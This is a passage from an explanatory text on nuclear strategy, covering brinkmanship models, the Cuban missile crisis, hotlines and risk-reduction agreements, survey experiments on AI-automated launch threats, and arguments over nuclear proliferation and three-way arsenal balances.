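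Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance." With the gain of 1 and the loss of 100 used earlier, a Soviet move against West Berlin is not worthwhile if it carries more than a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, even if Soviet leaders are sure that no American president would start one on purpose.

A side can deter by threatening to use limited forces in a small war that it expects to lose, because that war might become a general one. Schelling gave the example of the West sending an armoured column towards Berlin after the Soviet Union had blocked the roads. The column might well lose, but fighting between American and Soviet troops could spread in ways that neither government could predict. He replaced the idea of a single tripwire with a series of them, each with some chance of setting off a general war.

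Deliberately creating such a risk is called *brinkmanship*. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, with the two adversaries roped together on it. Neither knows exactly where they would slip, whereas at the edge of a cliff each could see that the other was safe until he chose to jump.

A state can use the same method for *compellence*, which means making an adversary do something or undo something it has done. Schelling imagined a box that runs a fixed chance each day of starting a total war until the adversary complies. If the war were certain, the adversary would have no time to comply. A daily chance of 1 percent gives it time, but the risk reaches about 26 percent after 30 days. The owner of the box runs the same risk, and the threat works only if the adversary knows about the danger and can end it by complying.

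### A brinkmanship contest in numbers

The American political scientist Robert Powell turned these ideas into formal models in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In a simplified version, a side stays in the contest for another step as long as

r × D < q × V

where

- r is the risk of disaster that the next step adds,
- D is how much worse disaster would be than backing down now,
- q is the chance that the other side backs down at that step,
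- V is how much better winning would be than backing down now.

The left side is the expected loss from staying in, and the right side is the expected gain. The formula leaves out gains from later steps, and it works best when r is small.

Suppose a defender values the disputed territory four times as much as its challenger does. Each thinks there is an even chance that the other will back down next.

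| | Defender | Challenger | Challenger with a larger arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from winning (V) | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss from disaster (D) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Chance the other backs down (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest acceptable risk per step | 1% | 0.25% | 0.42% |

If the next step adds a risk of 0.5 percent, the defender stays in and the challenger backs down. In the last column, the challenger has enough weapons to destroy many of the defender's in a first strike, which would reduce its own loss to 600, but it still backs down. It would have to cut its loss to 250 to match the defender's tolerance for risk. Stakes can therefore matter more than the size of the arsenal, especially when both sides have secure forces and neither can reduce its loss by much. But if the two sides care equally about the territory, the one that would lose less can accept more risk.

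Winning this way is dangerous even for the more resolute side, because ten steps that each add a 1 percent risk have a combined risk of almost 10 percent.

The more determined side can also lose, as Slantchev points out, because neither side knows how determined the other is. Suppose the next step adds a risk of 0.3 percent. The challenger bluffs so well that the defender sees only a 10 percent chance that the challenger will back down, while the challenger is 90 percent sure that the defender will. The defender can accept a risk of only 0.2 percent, so it gives way. The challenger can accept 0.45 percent and wins, although it cares much less about the territory.

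Slantchev also shows that brinkmanship may help only in a narrow range of cases. In one of his examples, a defender faces a challenger who may be weak or tough. Only a risk of war above 80 percent would make the weak type retreat, and no risk would stop the tough type. A defender that could threaten only certain war would resist if it thought the challenger was less than 80 percent likely to be tough. Being able to choose a smaller risk raises that limit to about 83 percent, though the size of the gain depends on the payoffs he chose.

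These models treat the risk as separate from the fighting. In a real confrontation, a bigger force is more likely to win locally but also more likely to start a nuclear war. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds this trade-off and finds that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the resolute side. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* similarly models states willing to fight a conventional war even though it could escalate by accident.

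Conventional force may also coerce through its direct effects. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a limited conventional threat can work against a nuclear-armed adversary if, among other things, the operation could succeed without reaching the level of escalation the challenger wants to avoid.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the main case of brinkmanship. On 14 October, an American U-2 photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy considered bombing them, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine". American nuclear forces went on alert, and Strategic Air Command soon reached its highest level of readiness short of war.

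Slantchev uses a small game to explain why a blockade could be better than bombing. The values are invented.

| What happens | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Americans attack, Soviets fight | −10 | −10 |
| Americans attack, Soviets do not fight | 5 | −15 |
| Americans blockade, Soviets respect it | 2 | −2 |
| Soviets run the blockade, Americans fight | −10 | −10 |
| Soviets run the blockade, Americans do nothing | −15 | 5 |

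If the Americans attack, the Soviets prefer to fight, so both get a payoff of −10. If the Soviets run the blockade, the Americans prefer to fight. The Soviets know this and respect the blockade. Both governments would fight if challenged, but the blockade leaves the Soviets with the decision whether to start the war. In the actual crisis, ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back from 24 October. The missiles already in Cuba remained, and work on them continued.

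On 27 October, three events took place that neither leader had ordered.

A U-2 from Alaska was sampling the air near the North Pole for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard for the pilot, Charles Maultsby, to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over the far east of Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. The American fighters sent to escort him home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the intruder for a nuclear bomber.

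The same day, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile destroyed another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had given the order without asking Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing the site that fired the missile, but Kennedy decided to wait.

In the Atlantic, American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew was overheated, short of air and out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. By Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him. Other Soviet submariners have disputed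 the story, and it is not clear how close Savitsky came to firing. B-59 surfaced that evening.

Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

The Cuban missile crisis gives mixed support to Schelling's theory that states can use the risk of losing control as leverage. Fear of losing control did push both leaders towards a settlement. Khrushchev had lost control of some of his officers, and Castro was urging him to strike first if the Americans invaded. Kennedy offered a concession that he had to hide from the public and most of his allies. But by 27 October both men were mainly trying to reduce the risk rather than exploit it. The nuclear torpedo aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 made war more likely but gave neither side leverage, because Kennedy almost certainly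 never knew about it.

### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

By later estimates, the United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in 1962. Some scholars think this is why Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Others point out that the United States also had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean and probably cared more about missiles so close to its coast. Political scientists cannot distinguish between these explanations using one crisis, so they have compared many crises.

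Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The side with more nuclear weapons achieved its basic goals in 54 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for the side with fewer. Kroenig argued that a state with a larger arsenal expects to lose less in a nuclear war (a smaller D in the brinkmanship formula) and will therefore run greater risks.

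*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined 210 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded some change from another state. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for other states. In a later book, Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that nuclear weapons are useful for self-defence but poor tools of coercion, because few targets believe that a government would use them to take something.

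The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Kroenig asked which of two nuclear states prevails, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear weapons help a state extract concessions from anyone. Neither study fits every case well. In 1969 a much stronger Soviet Union frightened China into talks, which fits Kroenig's view. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir. Schwartz and Horowitz note that sceptics regard this as failed nuclear blackmail, because India fought back and Pakistan had to withdraw.

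Neither study can settle whether superiority causes victory. Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 crises, because he counts each pair of opponents once from each side and some crises involve several pairs. They are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists wider difficulties, including how to decide which events count as crises and what would have happened otherwise. Crises are also a biased sample, because a weaker state that expects to lose may give way before one begins. Achen and Snidal pointed out this bias in studies of deterrence. The evidence is compatible with a modest advantage for the stronger side, but it does not show that extra warheads reliably win concessions.

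### Commitment by automation

A leader could also try to give up his choice over whether to retaliate. According to Slantchev, Khrushchev claimed during the Berlin dispute that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if fighting began. If the adversary believes that nobody can stop the response, it no longer matters whether retaliation would be rational. But if the response were automatic, a sensor error would start a war.

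Perimeter, the Soviet backup command system also known as Dead Hand, became operational in the mid-1980s. It worked in several steps:

1. Soviet leaders switched it on, probably in a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground shocks and air pressure caused by nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
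4. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker.
5. If the officers decided to launch, special rockets would fly over the country and transmit the order to the surviving missiles.

The Soviet Perimeter system automated the transfer of launch authority but left the last decision to people. Because it responded to explosions rather than to warning of an attack, it could make Soviet leaders less eager to launch on warning. They could switch it on, wait, and still expect retaliation if they died. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to make Soviet threats more believable to Americans.

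Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a public threat of fully automatic launch would be more effective. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to attack Russian forces with missiles or strike aircraft, but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the other two, he threatened to respond to such an attack with at least one nuclear weapon. He would give the order himself in one version, and an AI system would launch automatically in the other.

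The first experiment, in 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Thirty-five percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit nuclear threat. Automating the threat raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with the threat in which Putin kept control. It also nearly doubled the share who strongly opposed crossing his red line, from 10.9 to 20 percent.

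This version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, omitted this statement. Automation still made the threat more believable, but automation's effect on people's willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment surveyed 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Each of them saw all three versions.

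| Average answer from members of parliament | Vague warning | Putin decides | AI launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made members about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line, or roughly ten people in this sample. Yet they did not find the automated threat significantly more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

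In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO governments against building such systems. They also point out that a real government would have to prove to its adversary that the system was switched on, whereas participants in their experiments learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed it. Showing the adversary the computer code might reveal how to defeat the system, but if the government kept the code secret, the adversary could not rule out a bluff.

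## Signals, tacit rules and direct lines between leaders

A government that threatens retaliation must make clear which act would trigger it. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), adds that the adversary may need to know what the threatening side is not asking for. During the Cold War, the superpowers conveyed much of this through what their forces did and refrained from doing. They distrusted each other's words and had no fast way to communicate until 1963.

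### Limits that nobody negotiated

*Tacit bargaining* means reaching limits or understandings through actions, without explicit agreement. Each side must pick a limit it expects the other to pick too. Schelling tested this by giving puzzles to an informal sample of people. In one, two commanders who could not communicate each drew a line on the same map to show how far their troops would advance. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the armies would clash. Well over half of the players in each role drew their line along the river, while the other 15 players drew 14 different lines. A randomly chosen pair would have avoided a clash about 40 percent of the time. Among players who did not choose the river, only one of 56 possible pairs would have avoided a clash.

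The river was a *focal point*, a solution that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose it. A focal point need not be fair. The river may give one commander the better land, but the other has no way to propose an alternative, and any other line would probably lead to a battle.

"No nuclear weapons" is an easier limit to keep than "only small ones". Suppose one side decides to use nothing larger than one kiloton. The enemy may not believe an announcement of this limit and would then have to infer it from the explosions, but a few blasts of about a kiloton would fit a limit of one, two or five kilotons. If the enemy then fires a two-kiloton weapon, the first side cannot tell whether it broke the rule deliberately or misunderstood it, and no larger size is an obvious place to stop. With a limit of zero, both sides know that a single nuclear explosion breaks the rule.

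This limit rests on convention rather than physics. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons false in 1953 and wanted to break it down. But the convention exists as long as each side expects the other to observe it. Schelling had warned in 1960 that the first breach might largely discredit it for all later wars.

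Schelling's main example was the Korean War of 1950 to 1953. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long passages from *Arms and Influence* in which he listed the limits each side observed. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River into China. Its enemies did not bomb the vital port area of Pusan or American bases in Japan. According to Schelling, Chinese bombers based in Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets so that the raids counted as starting in Korea. MiG fighters, however, flew directly from Manchurian airfields, and some American pilots chased them back over the river.

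Both sides' restraint in Korea fits the theory, but it had other causes too. The American stockpile was small, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep it for a war in Europe, and the British prime minister flew to Washington to plead against using the bomb. Schelling himself did not recall preserving a tradition of non-use as an important consideration at the time. Whatever the reasons for the restraint, the war created a precedent that later governments could observe.

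Schelling saw another tacit bargain in Europe. In the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a European war could stay non-nuclear, yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs. Those aircraft would have been useless in a war bound to become nuclear. NATO was also building up its conventional forces, so each side was investing in the ability to fight without nuclear weapons.

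Tacit bargaining works less well when the message is more complicated than a line on a map. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), a political blog, objects that Schelling expected adversaries to understand messages sent by force much more clearly than they do. The American strikes on North Vietnam in August 1964 support this objection. President Johnson announced a "limited and fitting" reply to an attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Schelling admired how well the reply matched the offence. But the second of the two reported attacks, which prompted the strikes, almost certainly never happened, so the strikes answered something North Vietnam had not done. Within months, North Vietnam was sending regular army units south.

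### How messages travelled in October 1962

Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis needed words as well as signals, and their messages travelled slowly. On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a message of about 3,000 words proposing a settlement. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) says it took more than 12 hours to process, while 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline* gives nearly 12. Before Washington had drafted a reply, a tougher message arrived, demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to work out whether Khrushchev had changed his mind, lost control of his government or decided to ask for more.

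Both governments improvised ways to communicate. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. Moscow broadcast its second message on the radio, and on 28 October it broadcast Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw the missiles. An American television reporter, John Scali, carried proposals to and from Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of Soviet intelligence in Washington. American officials believed that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev, but Soviet records later indicated that he had no such authority and that his report reached Moscow too late to affect the decision.

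27east reports that White House advisers thought faster communication could have averted the Cuban missile crisis, or at least resolved it sooner. A quicker settlement is plausible, but prevention is doubtful because Khrushchev had already used a private channel to lie to the Kennedys. Earlier in 1962, he had assured them through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer, that he was sending Cuba only defensive weapons.

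### The hotline

Officials proposed a direct link as early as 1958 without success, according to the Stanley Center (2020). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), signed in Geneva on 20 June, required each government to keep its end of the link running continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

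The link carried text between teleprinters. Its main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as backup. Each side wrote in its own language, so the receiver's translators worked from the sender's exact words. Each side also made the tapes that encoded its outgoing messages and gave copies to the other's embassy, so neither had to reveal the codes it used elsewhere.

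IEEE-USA InSight reports that the hotline's designers never considered speech because it would have increased the chance of misunderstanding. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* adds that the encryption of the time was too limited for a telephone line. Text also gave leaders a record and time to consult before answering.

The line's first crisis was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. According to a CNN history quoted by Dead Presidents Daily (2007), Moscow sent the first message in the early hours of 5 June, Washington time, and McNamara telephoned Johnson in his bedroom to tell him. The American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Premier Kosygin and were told "Comrade", and Dobrynin later asked whether the president had meant the title as a joke.

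On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake. American carrier aircraft took off towards the scene, near Egypt, and Soviet observers could have taken them for American intervention on Israel's side. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. This is the clearest case of the hotline working as its designers intended, by letting one leader explain a military movement that the other side could see but might misread.

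Two days later, Kosygin warned over the hotline that unless Israel stopped its advance within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military". Johnson replied mildly and moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The fighting stopped that day, mainly because Israel had taken the Golan Heights and accepted a ceasefire.

RTÉ estimates that the two sides used the hotline about 18 times during the Cold War. That figure must count occasions rather than messages, since the leaders exchanged about 20 messages in June 1967 alone. Later occasions included the India-Pakistan war of 1971, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* adds that Reagan used it over Lebanon and Poland. It also says Carter used the line only once, but Simon and Simon, who studied his hotline exchanges with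 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, describe several. Brezhnev occasionally complained that Carter was breaking the norms for using it.

The hotline's equipment changed as engineers found better routes. Its cable was easy to break, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed through it. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* dates the satellite circuits to a 1971 agreement, though they did not work until January 1978. Fax machines, added in 1986, let leaders send maps, and email followed in 2008.

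### Agreements for dangerous contact

A hotline helps after something has gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to exchange routine information so that fewer events would look like attacks.

| Agreement | What the two sides tell each other | Mistake it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | News of nuclear accidents, unauthorized acts and unidentified objects on warning systems; notice of test missiles flying beyond national territory towards the other side | Taking an accident or a test for an attack |
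| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Ships' signals about their manoeuvres; three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea | Taking a close approach or a mock attack for a real one |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Notices in a standard format, sent between offices staffed around the clock | Overlooking or misreading a notice because it went to the wrong person |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | The planned date, launch area and impact area of every long-range missile test, at least 24 hours ahead | Taking a test for the start of an attack |

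Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, and required the two navies to meet every year to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common. But in 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there, a disagreement that better rules of navigation could not settle.

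If the 1988 rules on launch notices had applied in March 1980, the American officers alarmed by four Soviet missiles would have known about the test the day before. An attacker could disguise a first missile as an announced test, but not a large attack, because missiles from other areas would not match the notice. Notices help only if they reach the radar crews, and the notice of Norway's 1995 rocket launch did not.

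### Does communication prevent war?

*Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (2020) argues from the wars of 1967 and 1973 that the hotline contributed to crisis stability, and suggests that adversaries can trust each other to a limited extent without sharing an identity. But at the most dangerous moment of 1973, the two governments relied on other signals. On 24 October, Brezhnev sent a letter through his ambassador threatening to act alone in the Middle East. Washington raised the alert level of its forces worldwide before it replied in writing.

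Leaders can also use a direct line to mislead. In December 1979 Carter protested over the hotline against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed its president.

A later case better supports the value of communication. In October 2020, American intelligence indicated that Chinese officials feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later testified that he had called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that none was coming. Neither side attacked, but we do not know how much the call reassured Beijing.

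A direct call between leaders works only if the other side answers. In May 1999, after American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats in Beijing spent hours trying to reach officials who would talk to them. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it refused a call from the American defense secretary just after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. Russia's defense minister and top general also declined American calls for weeks after the invasion of Ukraine in early 2022.

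Refusing to talk can be a strategy. Schelling imagined two people in an aircraft who might have to parachute out and find each other. If one refuses to agree on a meeting place, the other has to fly more carefully. Chinese officials have made a similar argument, comparing crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage Americans to speed. The argument has some merit in peacetime, but refusing to talk leaves both sides without a ready way to communicate once an accident has happened.

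### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner two months earlier, and its intelligence officers were looking for signs of a Western first strike. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany, noticed this and advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response.

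Assessments differ on how close this came to war. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of war. A presidential advisory board disagreed in 1990, writing that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, using Eastern bloc records, that Soviet commanders knew it was an exercise and that the war scare is largely a myth. The limited alert suggests that some officers were worried, but there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders were preparing to strike.

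The hotline was available throughout, but neither leader is known to have used it. A government that suspects a surprise attack has little reason to ask the suspected attacker, because the attacker would deny it either way. In such a case, an officer's decision not to respond can be more reassuring than a message.

### Which channels operate in late 2026

The US-Russian channels are more developed. The hotline and the risk-reduction agreements were never part of New START, so they did not lapse with it in February 2026. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had carried about 25,000 notices under that treaty by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024, Russia used this channel to warn Washington about 30 minutes before firing a new ballistic missile, Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

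Leaders now often prefer to speak, and the Crypto Museum notes that they probably use a voice link separate from the hotline. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the presidents was not in use, but Trump and Putin have spoken repeatedly since 2025. In February 2026 the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had stopped in 2021.

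The US-Chinese channels are less developed. The two presidents have had a direct line since 1998 and the defence ministries since 2008, and in November 2025 the defence ministers agreed to set up more military channels. No public agreement requires either country to notify the other of its missile tests, though China did give Washington some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

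## The number of nuclear states

The hotline, SALT and the rules for ships at sea were agreements between two governments. Even after other countries had built the bomb, Washington and Moscow could treat nuclear stability largely as a problem between themselves, because Britain and France were American allies and China's force was small. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) attributed the peace among the great powers since 1945 mainly to nuclear weapons and to *bipolarity*, a world with only two great powers.

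### Two great powers or several

When there are only two great powers, each knows which rival to watch. In a *multipolar* world, with three or more, today's ally may be tomorrow's enemy, and a government may leave a threat for others to deal with. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would take on most of the burden of stopping Germany. During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect a third country to contain the other.

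Neither superpower depended on allies for its survival. By Waltz's figures, the Soviet Union accounted for more than 90 percent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending in 1978, and the United States for about 60 percent of NATO's. In 1914 Germany had followed Austria-Hungary into a crisis partly because losing its main ally would have endangered it. By contrast, the United States could oppose Britain and France over their attack on Egypt in 1956 without endangering itself. Governments also judge their own strength better than a coalition's, and Waltz believed that misjudging relative strength causes wars. Waltz (2000) repeated that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows.

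Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in a 1964 article, *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, that a system with several great powers is more stable than one with two. A government with one rival gives that rival all its attention and treats each of its new weapons as a threat. With four rivals, it can give each only a quarter of its attention on average, and a rival's new weapons may be meant for somebody else. Kenneth Waltz, who thought a system with two great powers was more stable, conceded in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that two great powers tend to overreact, because each sees any gain by the other as its own loss. The American war in Vietnam is a plausible example of such overreaction.

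More nuclear powers may also make an attacker less sure of escaping retaliation. Suppose Soviet leaders thought that an invasion of Western Europe carried a 50 percent chance of nuclear retaliation by the United States, a 30 percent chance by France and a 20 percent chance by Britain. If the three decisions were independent, the chance that at least one country would retaliate would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 72 percent.

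The Cold War can't settle this dispute, because bipolarity and nuclear weapons arrived at almost the same time. But Deutsch and Singer's argument seems weaker for nuclear weapons than for armies. A missile can arrive in half an hour from a rival that has received little attention, and weapons meant for one country often threaten others. American defences against North Korean missiles worry China, for example, and if China builds more missiles in response, India may feel less safe.

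### How the pairs multiply

Each of n states can come into conflict with n − 1 others. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two states form 1 pair, three form 3, five form 10 and nine form 36.

If every pair of nuclear states had a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war each year, one pair would have about a 5 percent chance of war over 50 years. With 36 pairs, the chance of at least one war would be about 84 percent. That figure greatly overstates the danger, because many pairs, such as Britain and France, have nothing to fight about. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) found no recorded military conflict in more than half of the nuclear pairs it examined. If only six of the 36 pairs were hostile, the chance would be about 26 percent, still about five times the risk with a single pair.

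### Three large arsenals

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. These estimates for the beginning of 2026 come from an updated version of *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The last column counts warheads on long-range missiles and at heavy bomber bases.

| Country | Warheads in military stockpile | Deployed strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
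| United States | 3,700 | 1,670 |
| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |

China's stockpile is still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but it is growing. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country. They also report that, in 2025, the Pentagon believed China had put missiles in more than 100 of its new silos.

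Three large arsenals are harder to stabilize than two. Two rivals can both be satisfied with equal numbers of warheads, but if each of three rivals wants as many as the other two combined, at most one can achieve that.

The problem remains even if each country wants only to be able to retaliate. Suppose each needs 400 warheads left after an attack, the number that McNamara thought sufficient, and each attacking warhead destroys half a warhead on average. Two equal rivals with 800 warheads each are secure, because an attack by one would leave the other with 400. But if two of three equal rivals attack the third together, they have twice as many warheads as it does and can destroy its whole force, however large the three arsenals are. If each attacking warhead destroyed only 0.4 of a warhead on average, three rivals could be secure, but each would need 2,000 warheads, compared with about 667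 each for two rivals.

The table applies the first assumption, half a warhead destroyed by each attacking warhead, to current stockpiles.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Stockpiles of the other two combined | 5,020 | 4,320 | 8,100 |
| Left after an attack by the larger rival alone | 1,500 | 2,550 | 0 |
| Left after a combined attack | 1,190 | 2,240 | 0 |

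To keep 400 warheads after a combined American and Russian attack, China would need 4,450. But the United States would then face 8,850 Russian and Chinese warheads, enough to destroy its entire force, and Russia would have only 325 warheads left after a combined American and Chinese attack. Both would have to build more, China would then have to do the same, and on these assumptions the race would continue indefinitely.

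The calculation exaggerates the danger because it assumes that attackers can fire every warhead in their stockpiles and find every target. If China had 400 warheads at sea in submarines that nobody could locate, it would meet the standard. Two rivals would also have to trust each other a great deal to attack a third together. Each would do better to stay out and let the other two destroy each other's forces, which would leave it the strongest of the three.

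American planners worry, more realistically, that a war with Russia might leave the United States with too few weapons to deter China. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress concluded that the United States had to prepare to deter both at once. Having a third major nuclear power also makes treaties harder to design. If New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads had applied to three countries, each would have faced up to 3,100 warheads from the other two. When the treaty expired, Russian officials offered to keep to its central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, but that offer did not limit China's arsenal.

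### Do new nuclear states become cautious?

Waltz did not expect the spread of nuclear weapons to end bipolarity, because a great power also needs an enormous economy and strong conventional forces. He argued that a slow spread might even make the world safer. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s because they expected to win easily and a defeat would not have been ruinous. A government facing nuclear weapons has to wonder whether it would lose two cities or ten, so it becomes careful. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons produce "caution in any state", especially a weak one.

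He also doubted that unstable countries would be the most dangerous. A government struggling to survive is unlikely to complete a weapons programme that takes many years. If rival factions fought over a country that already had the bomb, he thought they would have no obvious target for it.

Scott Sagan challenged Waltz's argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate between the two that shares its title with Waltz's earlier paper. He argued that even if political leaders are cautious, the weapons are handled by military organizations, which have their own habits and interests.

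Sagan expected officers to favour *preventive war*, an attack on a rival before it grows stronger, because they are trained to think of war as likely and would rather fight while they can win. In 1950 the US Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed considering whether to provoke a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. President Eisenhower rejected preventive war, but Sagan feared that some new nuclear states would lack civilian leaders strong enough to do the same.

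Waltz answered that generals have often been no keener on war than civilians. Elected leaders ordered the best-known attacks on nuclear programmes, which supports his point. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But those attacks also suggest that the years before a country has a secure nuclear force are dangerous, whether generals or civilians decide to attack.

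Sagan also worried that armed services neglect survivability. Wohlstetter and other civilians at RAND had to press the US Air Force to protect its bombers, and many American admirals were at first unenthusiastic about missile submarines, which competed with ships they preferred. Waltz thought that a small force could survive easily because a country can hide or move a few warheads, but Sagan doubted that the armed services would take the trouble to do so.

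Accidents were the strongest part of Sagan's case. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he drew on a theory by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to correct a mistake. Sagan found several such incidents in American records of the Cuban missile crisis:

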